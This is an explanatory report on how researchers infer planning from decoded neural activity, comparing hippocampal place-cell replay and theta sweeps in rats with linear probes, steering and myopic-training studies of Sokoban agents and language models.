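# Decoded futures and causal use: when is there evidence that a brain or a neural network plans?

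## What do planning, decoding and causal use mean?

Planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. Neuroscientists look for it in the brains of rats and people. Computer scientists have long written programs that plan, and some now look for planning inside artificial neural networks that learned by trial and error and have no built-in planner. In both fields, behaviour alone doesn't reveal the process behind an action, and a well-practised reaction can look just like foresight. So researchers record the activity inside the system and try to predict from it what the system will do.

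When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, brain cells that usually fire as it passes through particular places can fire in rapid sequence, tracing a path down an arm it has not yet entered. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, count these sequences among the evidence on how brains plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a neural network that plays a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. They fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity and could read the direction of its pushes up to 50 steps in advance.

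*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* presents sweeps like the rat's as a neural basis for planning a route while moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) conclude that a Sokoban network plans, based on more than decoding. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes an open debate over whether replay, a related kind of brain activity that occurs mostly at rest, simulates the future for the choice at hand or maintains memories without directly guiding behaviour. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it comes from using the word "planning" for several things.

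### Planning, plans and search

Different fields define planning in fairly similar ways. Bush and colleagues compare three definitions. In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In neuroscience, it is the selection of actions by how desirable their outcomes are. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers usually reserve the word for systems that consult an explicit model of their environment. The Sokoban network has no such model, so Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and ask only that the system predict consequences in some way. Under their definition, a system plans if it forms plans, if it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if the plans influence how it acts.

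Evaluation is the hardest of these to establish, because a system can have a plan without it. A plan here means a represented sequence of future actions, whatever produced it. For example, a driver who follows printed directions has a plan that determines every turn, but hasn't compared any routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues make the point formally. They call the system's current internal state z and a situation it may meet later s. A plan is *causally represented* if it passes two tests, one of prediction and one of causality. For prediction, a simple model m must recover from z and s the action that the system will take in s, with sufficient accuracy on average over future steps. For causality, if an experimenter alters z so that m gives a different action, the system must go on to take that action. *Search*, by contrast, is a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates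 their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. Neither test for a causally represented plan depends on how the plan arose, so a network could pass both with a single route that it produced in one go and never compared with another.

Planning by the three conditions falls between the two. Suppose a system forms one route, predicts that this route will leave a box stuck against a wall, and repairs the route. The system has evaluated a plan by its consequences. Whether it has also searched depends on whether the original and repaired routes count as rival candidates, which the definitions do not settle. Neuroscience has a similar borderline case. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that a brain in a familiar environment can infer the whole sequence of steps to a goal directly, by "recognition", without simulating one path after another. Such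 inference yields a plan, but it would count as planning here only if it takes account of where the steps lead.

We shouldn't expect search in a brain or a network to look exhaustive, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that K options at each of N steps give K to the power N sequences, so a Sokoban player with four possible moves faces more than a million sequences within ten steps. Any workable search must cut most of them off early, so it may leave traces of only a few incomplete candidates.

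The main rival to planning as an explanation of skilled behaviour is a *cached policy*, a stored mapping from situations to actions that the system uses without working out consequences at the time of choice. A habit is one example. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, explain the difference as one between computation and memory. A planner builds a tree of possible future states and adds up the value along each branch. A habitual system stores an estimate of how well each action has turned out in the long run, adjusts it slightly after each experience, and acts on it. The estimate reflects the distant future because it draws on past experience of long sequences, so a cached policy can seem far-sighted.

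A *revaluation test* can show whether a choice is a habit or depends on knowledge of its outcome. The test changes the value of an outcome, or the route to it, and checks whether choices adjust before any new practice. Dolan and Dayan describe the standard form, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then makes that food unpalatable. If the animal presses less when tested with a lever that delivers nothing, knowledge of the food's current value must be controlling the pressing. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

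A system can also work out consequences in advance. In *background planning*, it uses a model of its environment while it learns or rests to improve its cached policy, then only looks up the answer when it has to choose. Bush and colleagues' conditions cover only planning at decision time, and this report uses "planning" in the same sense. The restriction matters especially for the brain, because *The hippocampus as a generative model* suggests that replay may train the brain to do better in future without affecting the immediate choice. Such replay could run through future paths in detail without contributing to the decision that follows.

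### How a position decoder works

The hippocampus is a brain structure needed for memory of places and events. Many of its neurons are *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Researchers can estimate a moving animal's position fairly precisely from the activity of a few dozen place cells. Place cells also fire in ordered sequences that do not match the animal's current position, and these sequences are of two main kinds.

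*Replay* is a brief, time-compressed reactivation of place-cell sequences, mostly during rest or pauses. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reports that a typical event lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and is about 20 times faster than the run it corresponds to. The sequence may go forward or in reverse, and may start at the animal's position or lie far from it. Researchers detect most replay during *sharp-wave ripples*, short bursts of fast hippocampal activity at 140 to 250 cycles a second. *Theta sequences* occur mainly during movement. While an animal explores, its hippocampus shows a slower rhythm called theta, at 6 to 12 cycles a second. Within a single theta cycle, place cells fire in an ordered sweep that often runs ahead of the animal. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* notes that this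 shortens the interval between one place cell's firing and the next's to within dozens of milliseconds. The division between movement and rest is only approximate, since forward sweeps can also occur at decision points while theta is present.

To find out which places such a sequence corresponds to, researchers use a decoder. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues set out the usual method. First the animal runs along a track while electrodes record its place cells, and the researchers work out each cell's average firing rate at every position. This gives the probability of any set of spikes (the cells' electrical pulses) at a known position, on the assumption that spike counts vary randomly around the average in a standard way, the Poisson distribution. Then they turn the question round with Bayes' rule:

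P(position | spikes) ∝ P(spikes | position) × P(position)

They usually treat all positions as equally likely beforehand, so the last term drops out. Suppose that cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and once a second in the right arm, and that cell B does the reverse. In a window of 10 milliseconds, A fires once and B not at all. This is 20 times as likely in the left arm as in the right, so the decoder gives the left arm a probability of about 95 per cent. The decoder measures which place the activity resembles, and the rat may in fact be standing at the junction, in neither arm.

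Repeating this for successive windows gives a table of probabilities for each position at each time, in which a replayed run appears as a diagonal streak. But the probabilities in each window have to add up to one, so even meaningless firing will yield some position. Researchers therefore fit a straight line to the table, which assumes a run at constant speed, and compare the fit with those obtained after shuffling the data at least 100 times, for instance by swapping which cell is which. The result depends on the type of shuffle, because some shuffles destroy structure that any real recording would have, making it too easy for the real event to fit better than the shuffled data.

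### How a linear probe works

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. The numbers those units hold at a given moment are the network's *activations*. A recurrent network also keeps some of these numbers from one step to the next as its *hidden state*, which serves as its working memory. The network that Bush and colleagues study has three layers, and they examine a part of each layer's state that holds 32 numbers for every square of the Sokoban board.

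A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a variable from this activity. Bush and colleagues use one to predict, for each square, whether the next box to leave it will go up, down, left or right, or whether no box will leave it. They let the network play 3,000 games and label each recorded state with what happened later in that game. For each of the five possible answers, the probe multiplies each of the square's 32 activations by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Each answer has its own weights, 160 in all, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible, and the researchers then test the probe on 1,000 further games on new levels.

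Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful enough classifier could solve the puzzle itself from any faithful copy of the board, and its success would not be evidence about the network. Bush and colleagues also train the same kind of probe on the board alone. Only performance above that baseline is evidence of something the network has worked out.

The position decoder and the probe both measure *decodability*, the degree to which an outside observer can predict a variable from internal activity. Researchers fit a probe directly to what the network does later, but they fit a position decoder to the animal's current position. They then interpret a decoded path as a "future" path because it lies ahead of the animal or because the animal later takes it. The decoder also outputs places rather than actions, so it takes a further inference to get from "these cells represent the left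 arm" to "the rat intends to go left".

### From decodability to causal use

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, list four things that neuroscientists try to establish before they say that activity represents some feature of the world. The activity should be sensitive to the feature, carrying much of the information about it. It should be specific, so that most of its changes reflect changes in that feature. It should be invariant to other features. And it should be functional, supplying the information to later processes and ultimately to behaviour. Decoding accuracy is evidence of sensitivity, which they define as the mutual information between feature and activity divided by the entropy of the feature. This is the share of one's uncertainty about the feature that the activity removes. High sensitivity does not show whether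 anything else in the brain uses the information, and Taufeeque and colleagues give the same warning about probes.

Planning poses an extra problem because a system that searches will represent courses of action that it then rejects. Pohl and colleagues leave imaginings and hypothetical reasoning out of their basic framework because these need not match any state of the world. A researcher who scores a decoder against what the animal or network eventually did will count a correctly decoded but rejected option as a mistake. Accuracy measured this way can therefore be higher for a system committed to one course of action than for one weighing several.

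Testing the functional requirement takes an intervention. A representation is *causally used* when changing it changes behaviour in the way its content predicts. If activity in a network represents "push the box left" and an experimenter edits it to represent "push the box up", the network should push the box up. If the network only plays worse after the edit, the experiment shows that the activity affects behaviour, but not that it does so through its content.

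In brains, the oldest intervention is the *lesion*, the permanent destruction of a region. *Silencing* suppresses a region or a set of cells for a limited time, for example with a drug, so the animal can serve as its own control. In *closed-loop disruption*, equipment detects a neural event such as a sharp-wave ripple as it begins and interrupts it within milliseconds, often with an electrical pulse, but leaves the tissue alone at other times.

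Networks allow finer control because an experimenter can set any number inside them. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activity to push behaviour one way. To make a square stand for "up", for example, Bush and colleagues add the probe's weights for "up" to the activations at that square. *Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activity with activity recorded on another input and measures the change in output. *Ablation* removes or zeroes a component to see what depends on it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) uses a mild form of ablation that sets one stored part of the hidden state to zero and lets the network recompute it from the current observation. This removes what that part had carried over from earlier steps but keeps its activity close to its range in training.

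Lesions, silencing, disruption and ablation remove a component or its activity, so they test *necessity*, meaning whether the behaviour disappears without it. Steering and, in brains, artificial stimulation test *sufficiency*, meaning whether inducing the activity is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching can test either, depending on whether the patched-in activity erases or supplies the information of interest. Neither property implies the other, and neither is specific to plans. A rat that navigates by sight needs its retinas, and stimulating a motor nerve is enough to move its leg, but neither the retinas nor the nerve contains a plan of where to go. An experiment that tests for planning has to remove or insert the representation of one particular future while leaving the system able to act on another.

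## Why can the future be decoded from a system that does not plan?

Researchers often conclude that a system plans before anyone has run such an experiment, because a decoder or a probe can predict what the system will do. This conclusion assumes that activity represents whatever a researcher can read from it, and that a system which represents a future event must have worked it out by looking ahead. Either assumption can be false, even in very simple systems.

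### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name *decoder's dictum* for the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They find the dictum, stated or implied, in several influential studies and reviews, and they argue that it is false. By their own undemanding standard, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information, but a decoder tests only whether the information is there.

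Much of the paper's evidence comes from the visual system, where other methods have already shown what many regions do. Most neurons in visual area V5 respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet Seymour and colleagues, whose figures the paper cites, decoded motion from brain scans with 86 per cent accuracy in V1 and only 65 per cent in V5. The likely reason is a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which shows up in a scan but has little to do with how its neurons encode motion. Failures to decode can mislead too. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from scans of a region in the macaque brain, although recordings show that single neurons there respond strongly to identity.

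Ritchie and colleagues attribute these mismatches to what they call the greed of classifiers. A linear classifier will use any combination of measurements that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, adds that brain activity can be a reliable sign of a mental process without being the mechanism behind it, just as a fever can be a sign of an infection without causing it. Weiskopf thinks many decoding studies show that activity is a sign of a process and then claim to have found the mechanism. Weiskopf mentions one that decoded reward processing from 30 per cent of the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures, spread over nearly every major division of the brain, though it seems unlikely that processing rewards is the function of all that tissue.

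### The case for decoding

The dictum fails as a general rule, but there is a good argument behind it. If a brain or a network uses a code, some later stage must be able to read it. Neurons and artificial units respond, roughly, to weighted sums of their inputs, and a linear classifier also computes weighted sums. A single later unit could therefore pick up in one step any information that such a classifier can recover. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument in much this way, but they object that a brain may never use what a linear classifier can extract.

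The argument that decodable information is used seems stronger for artificial networks than for brain scans, the main target of its critics. No neuron receives a scanner's output, but the next layer of a network receives the same numbers as a probe. Recordings of place cells fall somewhere in between. Neurons downstream of the hippocampus receive spikes from individual place cells, though not from exactly the few dozen that an experimenter records. Neither case involves scanning artefacts, but later stages may still ignore the information or use it for something else.

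Researchers can get some evidence that a brain uses decoded information, without intervening on it, by linking that information to behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams and colleagues, who scanned people while they judged shapes and could decode the shape's category from two visual regions. Decoding from one region worked equally well whether or not the person answered correctly, but decoding from the other worked only on correct trials. This suggests that only the second region's information was guiding the answers.

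Pohl and colleagues turn this idea into statistical tests of whether a representation is functional. A researcher can hold the state of the world fixed and check whether the activity still predicts the behaviour, for example by predicting errors, or hold the activity fixed and check whether the state of the world improves the prediction. If it doesn't, information about the world probably reaches behaviour through that activity. Even when both tests succeed, the behaviour might be driving the activity, or the activity might merely accompany preparations that happen elsewhere. Anatomy sometimes rules out these alternatives; otherwise researchers have to intervene. In their example, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and reports of the perceived motion shifted towards that direction.

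Evidence that a system uses decoded information shows that the system represents that information, but not that it plans. A system can use information that predicts its future without looking ahead.

### An agent with one bit of memory

A hypothetical agent starts each trial at the bottom of a T-shaped maze. A light flashes on the left or the right, equally often, and the agent stores the side in a single unit of memory. It then takes three steps up the stem to the junction and three more to the end of an arm. It has learned a fixed rule from past rewards: turn left if the unit holds "left" and right if it holds "right". In a tenth of trials, it turns the wrong way at the junction.

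A researcher now trains a probe to predict, from the agent's memory at the start, where the agent will be six steps later. The probe learns that "left" goes with the end of the left arm, and it is correct 90 per cent of the time. We can also express its success in bits. Before anyone reads the unit the two arms are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of one bit. Afterwards one arm has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is

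H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The stored bit therefore carries 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits of information about the destination. Its sensitivity is 0.53 on the scale that Pohl and colleagues use, where 1 is perfect. Yet the agent is following a cached policy and has not computed the consequences of going either way. It has no representation of what lies at the end of either arm, and it never compares the two.

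The six-step distance depends on the shape of the maze and the regularity of the agent's habit, not on how far the agent looks ahead. If each arm were 60 steps long, the same bit would predict the agent's position 63 steps ahead with the same accuracy. At three steps ahead, the probe would be right every time because every trial passes through the junction, but the stored bit would contribute nothing. So we can conclude little from a decoder's accuracy until we know how uncertain the future was to begin with.

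An agent that plans could give the same result. Suppose an agent imagined both arms, picked the better one, stored its choice in one bit and slipped as often as the habitual agent. The probe would again be right 90 per cent of the time, and the stored bit would again carry 0.53 bits of information about the turn. The habitual agent's bit is also functional, because the agent's turn depends on it. A later section discusses what an experimenter would learn by flipping that bit.

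### A hidden state adds no information to its input

The stored bit predicts the destination only because the light did. The same holds for any network that computes its hidden state from its input by a fixed procedure. If x is everything the network has received so far, h is its hidden state and y is some future event, then

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about the other. Anyone who has x can compute h, so h cannot reveal anything about y that x did not already contain. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*. It holds even when the hidden state helps to bring the future event about, because the input already determines the hidden state.

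Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. They proved that these numbers hold exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences produce the same numbers. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how much grammatical information a network has extracted, because the answer is known in advance and reflects a property of language rather than of BERT.

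A network can change the format of the information it receives. A Sokoban board determines which moves would solve it, but a weighted sum of the squares is not enough to identify them. If a linear probe can read the coming pushes from the hidden state but not from the board, the network's computation must have made them accessible to the probe. Ritchie and colleagues quote a similar point about vision, that the signals leaving the eye contain everything the visual system can act on, and the later stages put it into a form that can guide action.

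Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is more promising to study, but they knew of almost no attempt to define it rigorously. Even when information is easy to extract, that does not show how the network produced it. The network might have searched for a solution, or it might have recognised a familiar position and retrieved the response that usually follows. Any network whose last layer chooses an action by weighted sums must represent at least its next action in linear form, however it selected that action.

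The inequality applies to the whole history of inputs, so the choice of baseline matters. At the junction of the T-maze, the light is gone and the view is the same on every trial. The current view therefore carries no information about the destination, while the hidden state carries 0.53 bits. Comparing the two would show a large advantage for the hidden state, all of it due to memory.

The inequality also assumes that nothing random enters the hidden state. Brains are noisy, and a random fluctuation that tips an animal's choice could predict that choice better than any record of what the animal had seen. Language models usually fit the assumption better, because the randomness in their output enters when the system picks a word from the probabilities the model has computed, and each chosen word then becomes part of the input.

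### What the usual controls exclude

Some futures can be predicted without looking at a system's internal state. A rat running down a narrow track will soon be further along it. If 58 per cent of the events in a set of stories change the physical world, a decoder that always predicts such a change will be right 58 per cent of the time. Researchers can exclude these cases by comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only base rates, and then with a probe of the same kind trained on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board. If they encode the input poorly, the second comparison exaggerates how much the hidden state adds.

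Even a simple probe may learn part of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these labels, so the probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

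A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger probe could have learned almost any set of labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher could apply the same test to planning by assigning each situation an arbitrary but fixed "future" and measuring how well the probe learned it.

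Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, though memory is part of knowing a language. The representation also affects accuracy on control tasks, although the reasoning behind them assumes that success comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes used a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that scores a representation by how compactly it lets one describe the labels and doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. Control tasks are still commonly used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes.

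Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network with random connections, which received the same word representations as ELMo. This control tests whether training produced the accessible format. A linear probe labelled parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy on the untrained network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer. The random connections evidently preserved enough information for the probe to identify the word, and most words have a usual part of speech. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the untrained network scored 79.9 per cent, while ELMo's two layers scored 89.7 and 84.5 per cent. An untrained recurrent network may likewise retain information about a recent cue, so it is a sensible comparison for any probe that predicts the future from a system with memory.

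None of these controls rules out habit. In the two-arm maze, the probe copies a single bit, so it has nothing to memorise. The cue is missing from the current view, and the agent learned its rule in training. The result could therefore pass every comparison even if the agent does not plan. To find out whether the agent takes account of consequences, an experimenter would have to change them, as in a revaluation test.

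### Shuffle tests for replay

Each type of shuffle that researchers apply to replay tests a different explanation for a decoded path. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* describes two shuffles besides the swapping of cells. The first puts the time windows of an event in random order. Every window keeps its combination of active cells and every cell keeps its total number of spikes, so if an event scores higher than its shuffled versions, the order of firing must explain its score. The second keeps the spikes unchanged and shifts each cell's place field by a random distance, which breaks the link between the cells and the places they represent.

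Place cells often fire in bursts, and *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* points out that the spikes in a burst are not independent pieces of evidence. If a shuffle breaks up the bursts, the false positive rate exceeds the nominal 5 per cent. Because some shuffles are too lenient, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest accepting only events that pass several types of shuffle. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, for example, an event counted as replay only if it passed two shuffles on two separate measures and also met minimum standards for the quality and length of the path.

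An event that passes a shuffle test is probably an ordered sequence of places, but the test does not show what the sequence is for. An animal that has run the same route many times might replay it as a memory. In a maze with two arms, sequences that ran down either arm at random would match the animal's next choice about half the time.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A feature that predicts the future may be there because it is useful now. Suppose a language model has just produced "The capital of France". To continue with "is", it needs to represent that the sentence is about a place in France, and the same feature makes "Paris" likely soon afterwards. A probe could therefore decode "Paris" early even though the model has not prepared for it.

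Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write.) The alternative is *pre-caching*, in which the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will help with later ones. Training can produce pre-caching because later positions in a text can draw on the hidden states at earlier ones, so an error at a later position also leads training to adjust the earlier computation. In what they call *myopic training*, Wu and colleagues blocked this adjustment to earlier computation, so that each hidden state was trained only to help predict its own next token. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs but cannot learn to pre-cache, so pre-caching can be measured by how much worse the myopic model performs than an ordinary one.

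They first built a task that rewards preparation. A small network receives a series of random numbers x and must output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

where zₙ is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Usually the network only has to repeat the current number, but now and then it needs the sines of the previous ten. It does best to compute each sine as the number arrives. Probes showed that ordinary networks did so. When p was 0.01, about 90 per cent of the sines were never needed, and the ordinary network's error was still only 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one. A network that always output zero would have scored 1.26.

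The results were different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, and measured their prediction error. The error was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic model, and 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. The myopic model thus kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs account for most of what earlier positions contribute in a model of this size. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

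Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much wider gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, 2.53 for ordinary training against 3.29 for myopic. Their version of myopic training blocks somewhat more of the signal, which may explain part of the difference. They also identify another way a feature with no present use can arise, which they call *circuit sharing*. A language model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others where it is not, and its presence there need not be preparation for anything. In a network trained on the board game Othello, circuit sharing helped to explain why probes could recover squares that had no bearing on the next legal move.

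Rofin and colleagues studied which features make future tokens decodable in Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. They deleted features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear predictors to read tokens up to five places further ahead. The predictors tended to rely less on the features that mattered most for later tokens, which Rofin and colleagues take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This result is an average over many features in a fairly small model, so it does not rule out preparation in particular cases. A later section discusses possible examples, such as the coming rhyme words and story animals that other researchers have probed for.

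Pre-caching is not planning. The network that stores sines usefully prepares for the future, but it does not compare courses of action or predict consequences.

### How far ahead are the events of a story decodable?

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine several of these comparisons and add an intervention. They prompted four open-weight language models (OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) with "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model divided the 2,000 stories into 23,355 significant events and marked whether each involved a change within a character, between characters or in the physical world. An event could have more than one label. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 92 per cent of those events.

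The researchers used a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. They scored it by average precision, which measures how well a predictor ranks events that have a label above those that don't. A perfect score is 1, and the baseline, the score of a predictor that ignores the story, is about equal to the fraction of events that have the label. For the next event, the probes scored 0.754 in Gemma, 0.701 in OLMo, 0.656 in Mistral and 0.643 in Qwen, between 0.19 and 0.28 above the baseline. Scores stayed significantly above the baseline for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma.

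Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on the text alone. A separate model converted the story so far into a list of 3,072 numbers, either all at once or in chunks whose numbers they averaged. Probes on the hidden states predicted the next event better than probes on either version of the text, by between 0.04 and 0.09. From the second event onwards, they did not reliably do better than both versions in any model. A good summary of the text would therefore give most of the apparent range of lookahead. For example, a story about two quarrelling sisters is likely to contain more changes between characters, whoever is writing it.

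Even at the next event, the hidden state has an advantage over the text-based predictors only because its information is in a more usable form. The prompt never varied, so the text so far determined the hidden state and must have contained at least as much information about what came next. Jung and colleagues accept that a better text-based predictor might close the gap. Still, the advantage appeared in all four models. We would expect it if a model's state were already beginning to shape the event it was about to write, but also if the hidden state summarised the current scene better than the text-based predictors did.

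The intervention added the direction that the probe used to predict a change between characters to the hidden state, or subtracted it, while the model wrote a new story. In OLMo, adding the direction at the second-highest of six strengths raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24, over 100 stories per condition. The highest strength had larger effects, but a few stories became repetitive or contained no events. A random direction of the same size did not produce this two-way control.

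Steering failed in Gemma, whose events were the most decodable, so decodability was a poor guide to whether the direction would control the output. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, no strength both raised and lowered the share of events as intended, depending on the direction of the push. The lower strengths had little effect, the next made most of the stories degenerate, and at the two highest every story collapsed. The failure doesn't rule out that Gemma uses the information, since the researchers may have steered at the wrong layer or in the wrong way.

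The success of steering in OLMo is also limited, because steering changed the other types of event too and acted on every token from the start of the story. Steering throughout a story can change its general subject matter without altering anything the model had prepared for the next event.

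## Does decoded hippocampal activity predict the animal's next choice?

If place-cell sequences are plans, they should help predict where an animal goes next. Researchers can test this in any recording of an animal making choices, and much of the dispute over hippocampal planning has been about the results.

The forecast has to beat a simple rival, which is the animal's own history. In many mazes a rat earns food by alternating between a left arm and a right arm. Suppose it does so correctly on 80 per cent of trials. Anyone who knows which arm it visited last can then predict the next one with 80 per cent accuracy, without recording from a single cell. Knowing the last arm cuts the uncertainty about the next choice from one bit to about 0.72 bits. A sequence counts as a forecast only if it reduces what is left:

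I(next choice; sequence | history) > 0

If a rat alternates correctly on 95 per cent of trials, the alternation rule leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each choice for hippocampal activity to explain. Decoding can therefore do little to improve predictions of a well-trained animal's choices, and the animal's rare errors are especially informative.

### Sweeps at a junction

Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the CA3 region of the hippocampus while rats ran T-shaped mazes. As a rat made its decision, the position decoded from this activity swept down one arm and then the other. The sweeps ran ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which suggests that they represented places it could go rather than places it had just been. We would expect sweeps down both arms if the rat were comparing its options, but we cannot tell from them which arm it will take.

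In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded hippocampal activity in rats running through a forked maze at about 50 centimetres a second. As a rat approached the fork, cells for the left and right arms could take turns firing, with one arm per theta cycle and about eight cycles a second. They identified 141 periods in which the decoded arm switched over at least four cycles in a row, and 93 of these individually passed a shuffle test. Single cells skipped alternate cycles more when the choice was ahead than when it was past, so the pattern has some connection with choosing, and it did not depend on the rat pausing or looking around. But the decoded activity did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn, at least in rats that were still learning the task.

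### Replay towards a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, reported a closer match between sequences and behaviour. They trained four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 wells in the floor. On each trial, a rat first searched for chocolate in an unpredictable well, then returned to a "home" well that changed only between days. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable wells never repeated, so every trip home started from a new place. They recorded up to 250 place cells at once and collected 2,028 replay events over eight sessions.

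Replay events that began away from home ended at home more often than anywhere else, although the rats had spent more time in some other parts of the arena. The events also matched the path the rat was about to take more closely than the path it had just taken. This match held during the first 19 trials, so replay was not just repeating a trip the rat had already made that day. The rats also showed no tendency to face the way they were about to go, so replay was not just representing whatever lay in front of them. When a rat went somewhere other than home, replay again matched the path it took and represented home less strongly.

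Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, offer another explanation. The rats had received rewards at the home well many times, and replay may favour such places whether or not the animal is about to visit them. And if replay tends to avoid the path the animal has just taken, it will match the future path better than the past one, even without favouring the future path.

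The trips to other places are harder to explain this way. In the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021), an article about the dispute, Pfeiffer says a rat was more likely to follow the replay even when it should have wanted to go home. Loren Frank, who led the work with Gillespie, replies that replay may have reactivated an earlier goal and perhaps biased the rat towards it. Replay would then still have some influence on the next movement, though Frank regards the reactivation as an update to a stored map, not planning. Pfeiffer accepts that the data do not show whether replay guided the rats.

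In alternation tasks, a replay bias toward the next arm is almost impossible to distinguish from a bias away from the last one. *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* reports that replay on correct trials represented the route to the remembered goal more strongly than the route to the previous one (345 events, p = 0.0037). But the remembered goal in that task was always opposite the previous goal, so either bias would have produced this result.

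### Replay of arms that the rat does not choose

Other recordings show animals replaying places that they then avoid. Gillespie and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017) in which rats replayed a place associated with a shock before they avoided it. This replay could be a plan to avoid the place, but it could equally be a fearful memory that comes to mind near where it was formed.

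*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, a later study of rats learning to avoid shocks, provides little evidence of planning. Nearly all replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, and it favoured neither the safe arms nor the shock arms. Only two of the four rats produced any replay just before entering an arm. One twice replayed a shock arm and then chose the safe one. The other twice replayed a shock arm followed by a safe arm, which resembles deliberation, but both replays occurred on forced-choice trials, when the rat was not free to choose.

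Carey and colleagues (2019) ran four rats on a T-maze with food in one arm and water in the other, making them hungry on some days and thirsty on others. The rats mostly chose whichever they lacked, but replay shifted the opposite way, towards water when they were hungry and towards food when they were thirsty. This shift was present before the first run of the day, and running the maze did not reverse it. Gillespie and colleagues report that the content of replay on a given trial was unrelated to the run that followed.

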